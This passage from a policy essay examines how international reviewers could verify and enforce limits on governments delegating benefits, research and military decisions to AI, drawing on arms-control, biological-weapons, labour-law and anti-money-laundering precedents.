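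If AI caused that drop, it did so within three months, a twelfth of a three-year reporting cycle. But the study didn't randomly assign patients to the two periods, and the centres became much busier, going from 795 colonoscopies in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Hurried doctors may therefore explain part of the difference. Caseworkers also may not lose their judgement at the same speed.

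A study of airline pilots suggests that some skills last longer than others. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found that their ability to fly by hand had held up fairly well despite years of automation. The pilots had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the plane's position without the map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Deciding a disability claim is nearly all mental work, so the skill it takes may be one that fades sooner.

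Offices may not notice that their staff have lost a skill until they need it. Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied an accounting firm that had used a program to manage its clients' fixed assets. It became clear how much the firm's accountants had forgotten about that work only after the firm stopped using the program.

New staff may never acquire the skill. In a randomised experiment by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026), 52 mostly junior programmers learned an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. The experiment covered only one short task, and some of the programmers who asked the assistant for explanations as well as code did well. But it is better evidence than surveys because it measured what people could do.

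When Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53, some also feared losing the deeper technical knowledge they needed to check Claude's work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that junior jobs have since become a smaller share of the company's technical hiring. By August 2026, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

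None of this measures lost ability, and managers at Anthropic now put more emphasis on judgement when they hire. But senior programmers start as junior ones, so a company that hires fewer juniors may have too few experts in ten years, even if it has enough today. Reviewers could not detect this from override rates.

AI doesn't reduce skill in every job. In January 2026, Anthropic estimated what would remain of various occupations if Claude took over the tasks people already used it for. Travel agents would lose complicated planning and keep selling tickets, while property managers would lose bookkeeping and keep negotiating contracts. These projections cover which tasks would remain and don't measure anyone's competence, but they suggest that reviewers should ask which part of a job AI has taken over before asking how much.

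An agreement could measure reversibility fairly directly. Each agency could report how many of its staff had decided at least 50 cases without AI in the past year. It could also switch its AI system off for a week each year and record how many claims its staff decided and how many of those decisions survived appeal. American aviation regulators have similarly encouraged airlines since 2013 to let pilots practise flying by hand so that they keep the skill. The week would cost money and create a backlog, but a government's refusal to try it would also be useful information for reviewers.

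### The case for patient review

Periodic review may be better suited to slow change than to sudden breaches. If an agency switches all its claims to AI in a month, the next report describes something that has already happened. But reviewers receive five reports on the visa service as its figure rises from 10% to 30%. They can first ask what the figure includes, then which offices account for the rise, and later why a promised training course never took place. An ILO expert can serve for up to 15 years, long enough to follow one country through all five reports. The research on torture also supports this view, since the gains there came mainly from repeated reviews.

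Repeated reviews also give people in the country under review time to learn how to use the process. A union that misses the first report can prepare for the second, and a journalist who has seen three sets of figures can write about the trend.

This is a good argument for keeping regular review, provided the reviewers keep comparing against the original baseline. The argument is weaker where it relies on reviewers building up pressure, because a benefits agency that gives way at the fifth report may have nobody left to decide claims. Pressure may also fade as people get used to the new arrangement, since claimants who have never dealt with a caseworker are unlikely to demand one. Patience therefore seems reasonable for services that can still pass the test of a week without AI. Reviewers should treat a service that fails as an urgent case, even if its figures have risen by only four points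 since the last report.

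## Military and security decisions

A defence ministry can lawfully refuse most of what reviewers would ask of a benefits agency. No army will let foreign reviewers plant faulty proposals in its targeting software as a test, and publishing how long its officers take to approve a strike would reveal how fast an enemy needs to attack. Yet states have come closer to discussing an actual limit on delegation for weapons than for any other use of AI.

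### What governments may keep secret

Most agreements that require disclosure make an exception for security. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade of 1947 doesn't require a government to supply information if "it considers" that disclosure would harm its essential security interests, which largely leaves the decision to that government. The EU's treaties contain a very similar clause, and the EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

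Some exemption from reporting on military and security decisions is reasonable, and no major military power would join an agreement without one. But governments could stretch it. Suppose an interior ministry uses AI to decide visa applications and then adds a check against a terrorist watch list. The ministry could call the whole system a security matter and stop reporting on it. Reviewers couldn't tell whether it was protecting the watch list or hiding that its visa officers no longer read applications.

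An agreement could keep the exemption narrow by requiring governments to report how many systems they are withholding and in which fields. A domestic inspector or parliamentary committee with security clearance could then check the number. Publishing totals need not reveal much about secret work. American intelligence agencies, for example, report each year how many foreigners abroad they target under a surveillance law called Section 702 (268,590 in 2023) without naming any of them. They could also report how many names an AI system proposed for a watch list and how many of those an analyst rejected. Foreign reviewers would still have to trust the inspector, and they might trust one in Norway but not one in a country where the inspector answers to the president.

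### Two more years to write the rules

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty, restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. For more than ten years its members have discussed autonomous weapons, which can find and attack targets without a person approving each attack. On 21 November 2026, after a week of talks in Geneva, they gave themselves two more years. The conference's president said the 128 members had agreed to "launch the elaboration of an international instrument", according to *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP story in The New Indian Express. Some countries had objected to the word "negotiate".

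The agreement leaves open whether the instrument will be legally binding. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters story in The News International. The chair had to cancel some formal meetings because Russia objected to the rules of procedure.

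Supporting a binding treaty in principle is easier than agreeing to start from a particular text. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a count close to Reuters' figure. By September 2025, 42 countries had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the existing draft. They included France and Germany but not Britain, whose silence Article 36 criticised in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*. A year later the number had passed 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

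The remaining countries don't all want the same thing. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, records several of their positions. Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and thought autonomous weapons might reduce harm to civilians. It accepted that people should control such weapons but wanted the form of control "left up to states to decide". Britain wanted a way forward with broad support, and China wanted a mandate that everyone could accept. Neither committed to binding rules. Austria replied, in effect to all three, that another round of discussion without a clear aim would solve nothing.

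Because the CCW works by consensus, any member can block a reporting requirement, just as it can block the treaty itself. Supporters could negotiate a separate treaty outside the CCW, as supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did in 1997. The mine ban treaty requires annual reports on stockpiles and their destruction, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated in the same way might get proper reporting fairly quickly, but mostly from countries that have few such weapons.

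### What the draft asks of states

The most developed text is a set of "elements" that government experts adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026. It describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" in a way that kills, without a human operator intervening.

The word "capable" affects which weapons a state would have to report. The group's chair explained, in a United Nations transcript of the last day, that it refers to what a system can do, regardless of its purpose. A state therefore couldn't leave a weapon off a list by promising that an operator will always be involved. But the chair also distinguished weapons sent against specific targets chosen by personnel, such as one enemy formation, from weapons that are given only a category of target and choose within it. The second kind is clearly covered, but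 the first apparently isn't. An inspector couldn't tell by looking at a weapon which kind of instruction it would receive.

The legal scholar Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that a government can't always say in advance which equipment belongs to an autonomous weapon. In a network, one sensor may find a target, a second may confirm it and a computer elsewhere may assign a missile. Each may do a different job in the next attack, so the equipment that counts as the weapon changes with circumstances.

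The fullest public version of the text on human control is in an earlier draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), which called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It said states should keep autonomous weapons under a responsible chain of command, limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and be able to switch them off in time. It also said a weapon shouldn't be able to change its mission significantly by itself. The draft called for training, understandable displays and measures against automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too readily.

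These provisions cover most of what effective human control requires, including the operator's information, skill and authority, but they don't say how much time the operator must have to decide. A navy could give its officers ten minutes and a drone unit could give its officers four seconds, and both could call their arrangements appropriate to the context.

Negotiators argued about the phrase until the end. In the last week, "judgement and control" became "control and human judgment". Greece preferred the old order but accepted the new one because the text made clear that people exercise the control. Human Rights Watch (2026) had wanted "human" attached to both words, presumably so that nobody could argue that software may exercise the control.

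In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross thought the July version good enough to start negotiations but wanted to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. A bus, by contrast, may be a lawful target while it carries soldiers but carry schoolchildren later the same day. Both rules would also help reviewers, because it is easier to find out what a weapon is designed to target than how carefully someone supervised it.

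### Reviews without reports

The December 2025 draft relied on each state to check its own weapons. Under Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a state acquiring a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use. The state doesn't have to publish the result or tell anyone that it carried out a review. The draft encouraged states to share their review practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. It required them to investigate incidents that might involve violations, but only through "effective internal mechanisms", and didn't require them to report to anyone abroad.

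Later changes gave outsiders little more. In another transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair says he cut one of the closing paragraphs to what was needed "without dictating or interfering in internal matters". He also deleted a paragraph because some delegations wouldn't accept the word "shall" in it and he thought "should" might weaken states' existing duties. Austria regretted the deletion, noting that the paragraph dealt with manufacturing.

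Turkey, which hasn't joined the 1977 protocol, then formally stated its own interpretation of the text. It said that it would carry out reviews only to the extent of its existing obligations, and that the text did not require anyone to share source code or training data. It also said the group's work should not be a step towards a binding treaty. Other governments may interpret the text more generously, but Turkey would cite this statement if a reviewer asked for its weapons reviews.

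### The same drone with or without an operator

Inspectors under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty could tell a banned SS-20 missile from a permitted SS-25 by measuring neutron emissions. No such test can distinguish a drone that waits for approval from one that doesn't, because both can have the same camera, chip and explosive and differ only in whether the software shows the operator a target and waits. A unit could change that setting minutes after inspectors left and change it back before they returned.

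Air defence crews have worked for decades with systems, such as the American Patriot, that can either wait for the crew to approve each launch or fire automatically. Knowing which setting is in use isn't enough to tell whether the crew is in control. In March 2003 a Patriot system classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. Its crew had about a minute to decide, and approved the launch that killed both men on board.

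When an enemy jams the radio link to a drone, an army can either lose the drone or let it finish the attack alone, so armies at war have a strong reason to build drones that don't need the link. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, points out that nobody can verify afterwards what such a drone saw or targeted. A government could truthfully report that its operators approve every strike when they have a connection. But if jamming cut the connection on six flights out of ten, most strikes might go ahead without approval.

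Delegation can also happen well before a launch. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Arms Control Association, 2026), Daryl Kimball's remarks to a conference of Nobel laureates, quotes the commander of American nuclear forces as saying that AI is "now integral" to the command's mission of analysing vast streams of data. Kimball worries that the resulting speed may endanger human oversight of both decisions and the plans behind them. An officer who chooses from three options that software has picked out of thousands is in much the same position as the scientists who vote on a ranked list of grants. Examining wreckage or a captured drone would not reveal this kind of delegation.

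### Annual declarations on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows the limits of self-reporting when the work is secret and nobody inspects it. The treaty bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, and has nearly 190 members but no inspectorate. Its members tried to negotiate an inspectorate in the 1990s, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

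The members exchange information under a system they agreed on in 1986 and expanded in 1991. By 15 April each year, every government is supposed to submit forms that list its highest-security laboratories, defensive research programmes and vaccine factories, report unusual outbreaks of disease, and describe any offensive or defensive programme it has run since 1946. UN staff circulate the forms but don't assess them, and a government can keep its answers from the public.

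Fewer than 60 countries a year submitted the forms in the 1990s. By the mid-2020s a little over 100 did, so about four in ten members still sent nothing. This is poor participation, given that many small countries could complete the forms by writing "nothing to declare" on most pages.

Even open societies leave secret work out of their declarations. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that American agencies had built a small germ factory from parts anyone could buy, and had copied a Soviet bomblet designed to spread disease. The United States had declared neither project. Officials said the projects were defensive and therefore lawful, and they may well have been right, but the United States would hardly have accepted the same explanation from Russia.

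### What the Soviet Union declared

The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention and then broke it by running a large offensive programme. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas report in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012) that the programme employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in Biopreparat, an organisation that also did civilian work. In the first exchange of declarations under the convention, in 1987, the Soviet government listed some of the laboratories involved but did not admit to having an offensive programme.

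The Soviet Union had already lied about the worst known accident in its biological weapons programme. In April 1979 at least 66 people died of anthrax in the city of Sverdlovsk, and the authorities blamed tainted meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, found that explanation plausible in the 1980s. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he led a team to the city to interview victims' families and map where the victims had been during the day. Meselson and colleagues (1994) found that on one Monday most of them had been in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory. Animals had died in villages further along the same line, a pattern that tainted meat would not explain.

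Western governments learned the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme mainly from people who left it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described work that could not have been inferred from the Soviet declarations.

In 1992 Boris Yeltsin's new government filed a form admitting that an offensive biological weapons programme had continued until that March. American and British officials thought the declaration understated the programme, and Russia never opened its main military laboratories to them. Since 2021 the United States has said that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

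Yeltsin's officials made the admission because the government had changed, not because of a reviewer's question. This fits the finding that new democracies were unusually candid in their torture reports. The form also mattered a little, because members had added the question about past programmes only the year before, which gave the officials a reason to write something down. An agreement on delegation could include a similar question about past practice, which a new government could answer with the blame falling on its predecessor.

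### Reporting procedures instead of operations

A defence ministry could describe its rules without revealing any operation. It could say which ranks may authorise an autonomous attack, whether a unit in the field can change the approval setting, how operators train, and how many weapons one operator may supervise. The CCW already has a model for such reports, since members that have accepted its amended protocol on mines report each year on matters such as training, legislation and technical requirements. American law also requires the Pentagon to report to Congress on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, so it already has to collect part of this information.

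Reviewers could learn quite a lot from some of these rules. If one operator may supervise 20 drones, and all of them find targets within ten minutes, she has an average of 30 seconds for each. Reviewers could ask how anyone checks for civilians in that time, as they could ask about the caseworkers with less than two minutes per file. The answer would still describe only compliance on paper, because a unit under fire may ignore the limit and its commanders may prefer not to know.

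### Confidential exchanges between rivals

Governments may tell a rival things they won't tell the public if the rival does the same. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, included data exchanges twice a year and up to 18 inspections. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Fujimoto and Benz suggest it may be too early for AI arms control of that kind. They point to confidence-building measures, which aim to reduce risk through openness and cooperation without setting limits.

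Such exchanges can change an official's mind, as one over biological weapons did. In 1991 British and American experts visited Biopreparat sites, and a Soviet team then visited American ones. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official on that team, had assumed that the Americans were cheating too, and no American declaration had convinced him otherwise. He wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that the run-down buildings he saw on the visit did convince him. He soon left the programme and moved to the United States.

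The exchanges grew more formal in 1992 but broke down within a few years over access to military sites. They also worked partly because visitors could see when a fermentation hall was empty. A Chinese officer visiting an American drone unit would see operators approving strikes on a screen, but she couldn't tell from this whether they would do so in wartime. Confidential exchanges on delegation therefore seem more useful for preventing misunderstandings, for example by explaining what a drone does when it loses its link, than for detecting violations. The United States and China might start with the channel for AI incidents that they agreed on in 2026.

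### Investigating after an incident

An attack leaves evidence in the country that suffered it, so investigators don't need the attacker's permission to collect it. In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near people sheltering at the station. Forensic analysis showed that the drone had been steering with a commercial Nvidia chip and had no link to an operator, which is very clear evidence of delegation.

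Such an investigation can show that nobody was controlling the drone at the end, but it can't easily establish what the operators knew when they launched it, because any such records are in Russia. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a partial solution in a 2013 paper on compliance with a possible autonomous weapons treaty. For every attack, a state would keep a sealed record of what the operator saw and ordered. It would send an international body only a "hash" of the record, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Nobody can reconstruct the file from the string, but changing a single word produces a different string. If investigators later asked about an attack, the state could show them the record, and they could use the hash to check that nobody had altered it.

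The method would expose a government that rewrote its records after a scandal. A government could still invent a record before sending the hash, but it would not know which attacks would later cause trouble, and a short treaty deadline would give it only minutes. Sealed records would show that an operator pressed a button, but not whether she had thought about it. States would also have to agree to hand over the records, which seems unlikely during a war.

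### Whether weak declarations are better than none

One argument for declarations is that a false one can hurt the government that made it. Once a government has signed a declaration, a defector or a journalist can contradict it, and the government can't claim that it never took a position. Officials in the defence ministry also have to decide what to write, so at least one of them has to ask what its drone units actually do. Some may refuse to sign a declaration they know is false.

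The opposite argument is that declarations reassure people who ought to be worried. The Soviet Union submitted its declarations while running the largest biological weapons programme in history, and an able scientist believed its claim that contaminated meat had caused the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. Honest states are also put at a disadvantage, because their declarations inform rivals who submit false ones. A defence minister might cite a rival's declaration of compliance as a reason to cut the budget for monitoring that rival, although intelligence services are probably too suspicious for this to happen often.

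The usefulness of the reports depends largely on how the form words its questions. No evidence could disprove an answer such as "Our forces exercise context-appropriate human judgement", so it offers only reassurance. A more specific answer would be "An operator approves every individual strike by this type of drone, and the drone aborts its attack if it loses contact", which a single wreck with no working radio could show to be false. Governments with something to hide would resist questions that require such specific answers, and under the CCW's consensus rule any one of them could keep those questions off the form.

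## What follows when a state is found in breach

Suppose reviewers get clear evidence that a state has broken its limit on delegation. A drone whose operators supposedly approve every strike is found with no working radio, or a blind sample at the benefits agency shows that its two caseworkers no longer decide anything. The reviewers report the breach, but they can't fine anyone, so the outcome depends on the government they have criticised and on other states.

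### From a letter to a call for sanctions

The ILO can respond to a breach with comments from its experts, public questioning by the Conference Committee, and practical help, such as with drafting a law or training inspectors. If a government ignores the recommendations of a commission of inquiry, Article 33 of the ILO's constitution lets the Governing Body recommend any action it thinks "wise and expedient to secure compliance", which can include sanctions. *How International Labor Law Is Actually Enforced and Why It Matters* (Menashe, 2026) counts only three uses of this power, against Myanmar in 2000 and 2025 and against Belarus in 2023. Even then, member states had to carry out any sanctions themselves.

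Help for the benefits agency might mean a statistician to set up its logs or money to retrain caseworkers. Criticism might also work, since claimants and their relatives vote. But the agency saves 58 salaries a year by leaving things as they are, and a minister may prefer bad publicity to paying those salaries.

### Do breaches call for help or for penalties?

Scholars of international law have argued since the early 1990s about how to respond to a breach. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue that governments seldom break treaties on purpose. They reason that governments sign only treaties that broadly suit them, and that officials are used to following rules and don't have time to reweigh the pros and cons of each one. They call their view an assumption, not a proven fact, because nobody can sensibly measure how often states comply. For example, they ask how one would weigh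 Iraq's unbroken respect for Turkey's border against its invasion of Kuwait.

Chayes and Chayes trace most apparent breaches to unclear wording, weak capacity, or the time it takes to change an economy. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half of its members had fully reported their use of CFCs. An expert group found that most of the members behind on reporting were developing countries that couldn't collect the data without help, and sanctions would not have given them the ability to do so. Chayes and Chayes also consider sanctions costly, hard to organise and of doubtful use, so they prefer to clarify the rules, pay for technical help and make every state's conduct easier to see.

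Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, reply with a story about school orchestras. A school board member cuts rehearsals, and the orchestras in her district switch to easier pieces without her noticing. She hears few mistakes at their concerts or at those in a district that made no cuts, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. Similarly, states that can't punish cheating will mostly choose easy treaties, and their compliance with these is weak evidence of how they would behave under a hard one.

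A treaty is harder, or "deeper", the further it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with two countries that start with tariffs of 100%. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% can survive if each country knows that cheating would make the other abandon the treaty for two periods. As the cuts get bigger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty, so the punishment has to last longer. Under their assumptions, even a threat to abandon the treaty forever can't support a cut of more than about 37%.

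The historical evidence is mixed, but it mostly supports the view of Downs and colleagues that deeper commitments need stronger enforcement. The SALT II arms treaty of 1979 allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50% to 70%. Downs and colleagues cite research suggesting that the Montreal Protocol mostly required cuts that polluters were already prepared to make. Where states did deepen their commitments, as in world trade, they also strengthened the penalties. The WTO authorises retaliation unless every member objects, whereas under the earlier system the accused country could block it. The missile and nuclear arms treaties signed as the Cold War ended don't fit this pattern, because they made deep cuts without provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet Union was collapsing, so nobody knows how many of those weapons it would have kept without the treaties.

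Some breaches are also plainly deliberate. The Washington naval treaty of the 1920s limited the size of warships, and Japan's cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20%. A navy knows what its own ships weigh, so technical assistance would not have prevented this breach.

### Which theory fits delegation

For disability claims, Chayes and Chayes are probably right that states seldom breach agreements deliberately. Limiting the use of AI in these decisions costs a state money but gives no rival an advantage, and many breaches would come from confusion over definitions, missing logs or a shortage of trained caseworkers.

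Governments can also exploit unclear wording deliberately. The 1972 treaty on missile defence required early-warning radars to stand on the edge of a country's territory. The Soviet Union built some as far as 400 kilometres inside its border, and the United States didn't react. The Soviet Union then built one at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. Chayes and Chayes report that some observers thought the lack of an American reaction had contributed to this decision. Similarly, if reviewers don't comment when a state reaches 33% against a delegation limit of 30%, the state may go to 45% next time.

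The United States also used the same treaty's ambiguities. When the Reagan administration was developing defences in space, a legal unit in the Pentagon checked each test against an intricate set of internal rules and found that it complied. The rules were secret and no Soviet lawyer had approved them. The unit apparently applied them conscientiously, but Chayes and Chayes doubt that the United States would have accepted similar Soviet tests whose limits outsiders couldn't observe. A ministry's lawyers could likewise use secret internal rules to certify its "human oversight" of AI.

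The account by Downs and colleagues fits laboratories and weapons better, because a state that holds back in these fields may lose growth or military strength to one that doesn't. A promise in these fields can still be shallow. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Probably neither government wanted to give that decision to a machine, so keeping the promise requires them to give up almost nothing and wouldn't show that they would keep a more demanding one.

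A limit on delegation can also become deeper while its wording stays the same. Suppose a treaty signed in 2027 says that people must choose a laboratory's research projects. Laboratories will comply willingly if AI is slightly worse than people at choosing projects. But if AI is much better at it by 2032, complying will mean giving up a great deal of research. Five years of good reports, achieved with only advice, would then be a poor guide to whether states will comply in the sixth. States would therefore do well to agree on penalties while they still expect never to need them.

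### A worked example

Two countries, A and B, have agreed that people will choose their laboratories' research projects. The invented scores below show how well A does in one reporting cycle.

| What the two countries do | A's score |
|---|---|
| Both keep the limit | 4 |
| Both break it | 2 |
| A keeps it and B breaks it | 0 |
| A breaks it and B keeps it | 3 if breaking it gives a small advantage, 5 if a large one |

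If the advantage is small, A would prefer that both states keep the limit but is afraid of being the only one that does. Say A thinks there is a 60% chance that B is keeping it. A can then expect 2.4 points from keeping the limit (0.6 × 4) and 2.6 from breaking it (0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 2), so it breaks the limit. It would keep the limit only if it were more than two-thirds sure that B was doing the same.

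Better detection can give A the confidence it lacks. Suppose reviewers examine B and find nothing wrong. If they catch only 20% of breaches, their clean report raises A's confidence that B is keeping the limit from 60% to about 65%, and A still breaks it. If they catch half of all breaches, the same report raises A's confidence to 75%. Keeping the limit is now worth 3 points to A and breaking it 2.75, so A keeps it without being threatened, as Chayes and Chayes describe. The reviewers don't have to be very good, since in this example they need to catch just over a quarter of breaches.

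If the advantage is large, trust isn't enough to stop A from breaking the limit, because even if A is certain that B will keep it, A gets 5 points for breaking it and 4 for keeping it. A needs a reason to fear being caught. Suppose B would respond to a proven breach by dropping the limit itself for the next two cycles. A would then get 2 points in each of those cycles instead of 4, losing 4 in total. Breaking the limit for a one-point gain would then be worthwhile only if the chance of detection were below 25%.

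If A's score for breaking the limit alone rises to 9, A gains 5 points by cheating and still loses 4 to the punishment, so it cheats even if it is sure to be caught. To deter A, B would have to drop the limit for at least three cycles, or nine years under three-year reporting. Downs and colleagues quote Chayes and Chayes as arguing that a high chance of discovery deters violations whether or not sanctions follow. The example suggests that this is true when discovery itself removes the benefit, for instance when an embarrassed minister has to reverse the decision. Otherwise, as Downs and colleagues reply, discovery matters because of how others react to it.

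The arithmetic leaves out a good deal, including the chance that reviewers accuse a country that has done nothing wrong. It also leaves out the harm that retaliation itself does. If B punishes A for delegating by delegating more itself, two countries are handing their research over to AI. That can be harder to reverse than a punitive tariff, because the scientists who used to choose the projects may have left by the time the punishment ends. A better penalty would take away something else that A wants.

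### Penalties that other institutions impose

The ILO now relies on penalties of this kind, which it doesn't control. Menashe finds that trade agreements, courts and company codes of conduct increasingly use the ILO's standards and its supervisors' interpretations of them, even where the standards aren't legally binding.

American trade policy has the strongest examples. A 1930 law bans imports made with forced labour, but customs officers rarely used it for decades because it exempted goods that American consumers needed. Action against importers rose steeply after a 2015 act removed the exemption. Under the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, a government can bring a complaint about a single Mexican factory that stops its workers from organising, and the factory's owner can be penalised.

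Courts have also used the ILO's work. In *Demir v. Turkey* in 2008, the European Court of Human Rights relied partly on ILO standards when it recognised a right to collective bargaining that it had declined to recognise in the 1970s. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights went further in 2021 and used the non-binding recommendations of the ILO's supervisory committees to interpret binding treaties. A court hearing a benefit claimant's case could similarly use what expert reviewers had written about effective human control over AI decisions.

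These routes depend on terms that the reviewing body doesn't write. The United States brought a case against Guatemala under their trade agreement, and in 2017 the panel found that Guatemala had failed to enforce its labour laws. Guatemala still won because the United States had not proved that the failure affected trade by giving anyone a competitive advantage. Such a rule would not cover a benefits office that let AI decide its claims, but it might cover a delivery platform that exported its services. Under the newer North American agreement, the accused government must show that a violation did not affect trade.

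Menashe worries that outside enforcers apply the ILO's rules in ways that suit themselves. Company codes used to favour subjects such as workplace safety over the right to form a union, which managers liked less. More recent codes cite ILO standards more fully. Most of Menashe's evidence is about which rules these institutions use, and it doesn't establish how much working conditions improved as a result. The ILO has also had a century to build the authority that courts and trade negotiators now rely on, whereas a new committee on AI delegation would start with none.

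### Public lists and access to finance

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) attaches consequences to its reviews more directly. The G7 countries set it up in 1989 to fight money laundering, and later it also took on terrorist financing. Teams of officials from other countries visit a government and assess it against the FATF's standards. Since 2013 they have given two sets of marks, one for 40 recommendations, mostly about laws and institutions, and one for 11 results, such as whether the country actually confiscates criminals' money.

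The separate marks matter because a country can have good laws and still get poor results. In 2022 the FATF reported that 76% of the countries it had assessed had satisfactory laws and institutions, up from 36% in 2012, but that far fewer were getting good results. An agreement on delegation could mark countries in the same way. The benefits agency would get a good mark for its statute and a poor one for its caseworkers' ability to catch planted errors.

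The FATF can put a country with serious weaknesses on a public "grey list", with an agreed plan and deadlines for fixing them. It asks other countries to take precautions or stronger measures against those on a much shorter "black list", which has included North Korea and Iran for years. The FATF can't fine a country, but banks take extra care with customers from listed countries because the banks risk heavy penalties at home if they handle dirty money. Some banks turn these customers away to avoid the trouble.

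Being listed seems to reduce the capital flowing into a country. A 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing cut inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average. That is a very large effect, and listing may not account for all of it, because listed countries often have other problems that would deter investors. Robert Kudrle's 2009 study of earlier blacklists of tax havens found no consistent effect on banking investment.

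There is better evidence that listing countries changes their laws than that it changes conduct. The political scientist Julia Morse (2019) found that listed countries were more likely than others to criminalize terrorist financing in the way the FATF wanted. But when Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers who wanted to stay anonymous and emailed thousands of firms around the world that set up companies, many firms were willing to help without proper identification. Firms in rich countries followed the rules less often than those in the tax havens that earlier lists had targeted.

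Powerful countries have also faced less risk of being penalized. In 2016 the FATF gave the United States its lowest mark for making the owners of companies traceable, but the country's other marks kept it off the grey list. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 after the invasion of Ukraine but resisted Ukrainian calls to blacklist the country. The countries whose delegation to AI would matter most are also powerful.

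### What would play the part of the banks?

A list of countries that delegate too much to AI would not currently have the same effect as the Financial Action Task Force's (FATF) lists. Banks avoid countries on the FATF's lists because dealing with them exposes the banks to legal risk. Nobody is fined for doing business with a ministry whose officials approve whatever the software proposes, and an investor might even take the listing as a sign that the country is efficient. States would have to pass laws that attach consequences to being listed.

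Advanced chips are the obvious good to deny a state in breach. The United States has restricted their sale to China since 2022, although it has changed the rules several times. Denying chips would hurt a laboratory but have little effect on a benefits agency that can process a year's claims on one server. It would also leave enforcement largely to the United States and a few allies, and China would reasonably suspect them of using the agreement to hold back a competitor. Menashe's worry about self-interested enforcers is much more serious here than for clothing factories.

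For many public decisions, a better penalty may be for other governments to stop relying on them. Courts enforce foreign judgments and send suspects abroad for trial, and medicines regulators accept one another's factory inspections. A country could stop doing so if reviewers found that the judge or inspector on the other side no longer had effective control of the decisions. The United States already does something similar in aviation. If its regulator finds that another country's aviation authority doesn't meet international standards, that country's airlines can't open new routes to the United States. Withdrawing recognition is a penalty directly related to the breach, and each country can apply it alone. It wouldn't work for AI research, because no other government needs to recognise the results.

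### When restraint moves the problem elsewhere

Penalties apply to states that have joined an agreement. If those states' restraint creates an opportunity for states outside it, the restricted practice may move there, which economists call leakage. The best-known case is carbon leakage, in which a country limits its factories' emissions and production shifts to countries with looser rules.

The OECD's anti-bribery convention has provided two tests of leakage. *Did the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention Increase Bribery?*, from the Duke Center for International Development, reports that bribery in Vietnam by firms from countries outside the convention rose enough to offset the fall among firms from member countries. Jensen and Malesky, whose list experiment found the rise, could not say why it happened. Bribery in Vietnam might have been rising generally, or officials might have demanded more from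 the remaining bribe-payers to make up for lost income.

Chapman, Jensen and colleagues (2021), in *"Leakage" in International Regulatory Regimes*, offered an explanation based on competition. In their mathematical model, firms decide whether to enter a foreign market and whether to bribe their way in. Each new entrant reduces the profit available to the rest. When the convention makes bribery riskier for firms from member states, fewer of them enter. This leaves more profit for firms from non-member states, so they gain more by bribing.

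Annual surveys of more than 1,500 foreign investors in Vietnam from 2010 to 2017 fitted this account. After the convention's stricter third round of reviews began, a smaller share of new firms came from countries that enforced it. Members' firms were also more likely to pay bribes through local subcontractors. But the data cover only one country, and Chapman and colleagues had no direct measure of which firms competed with each other.

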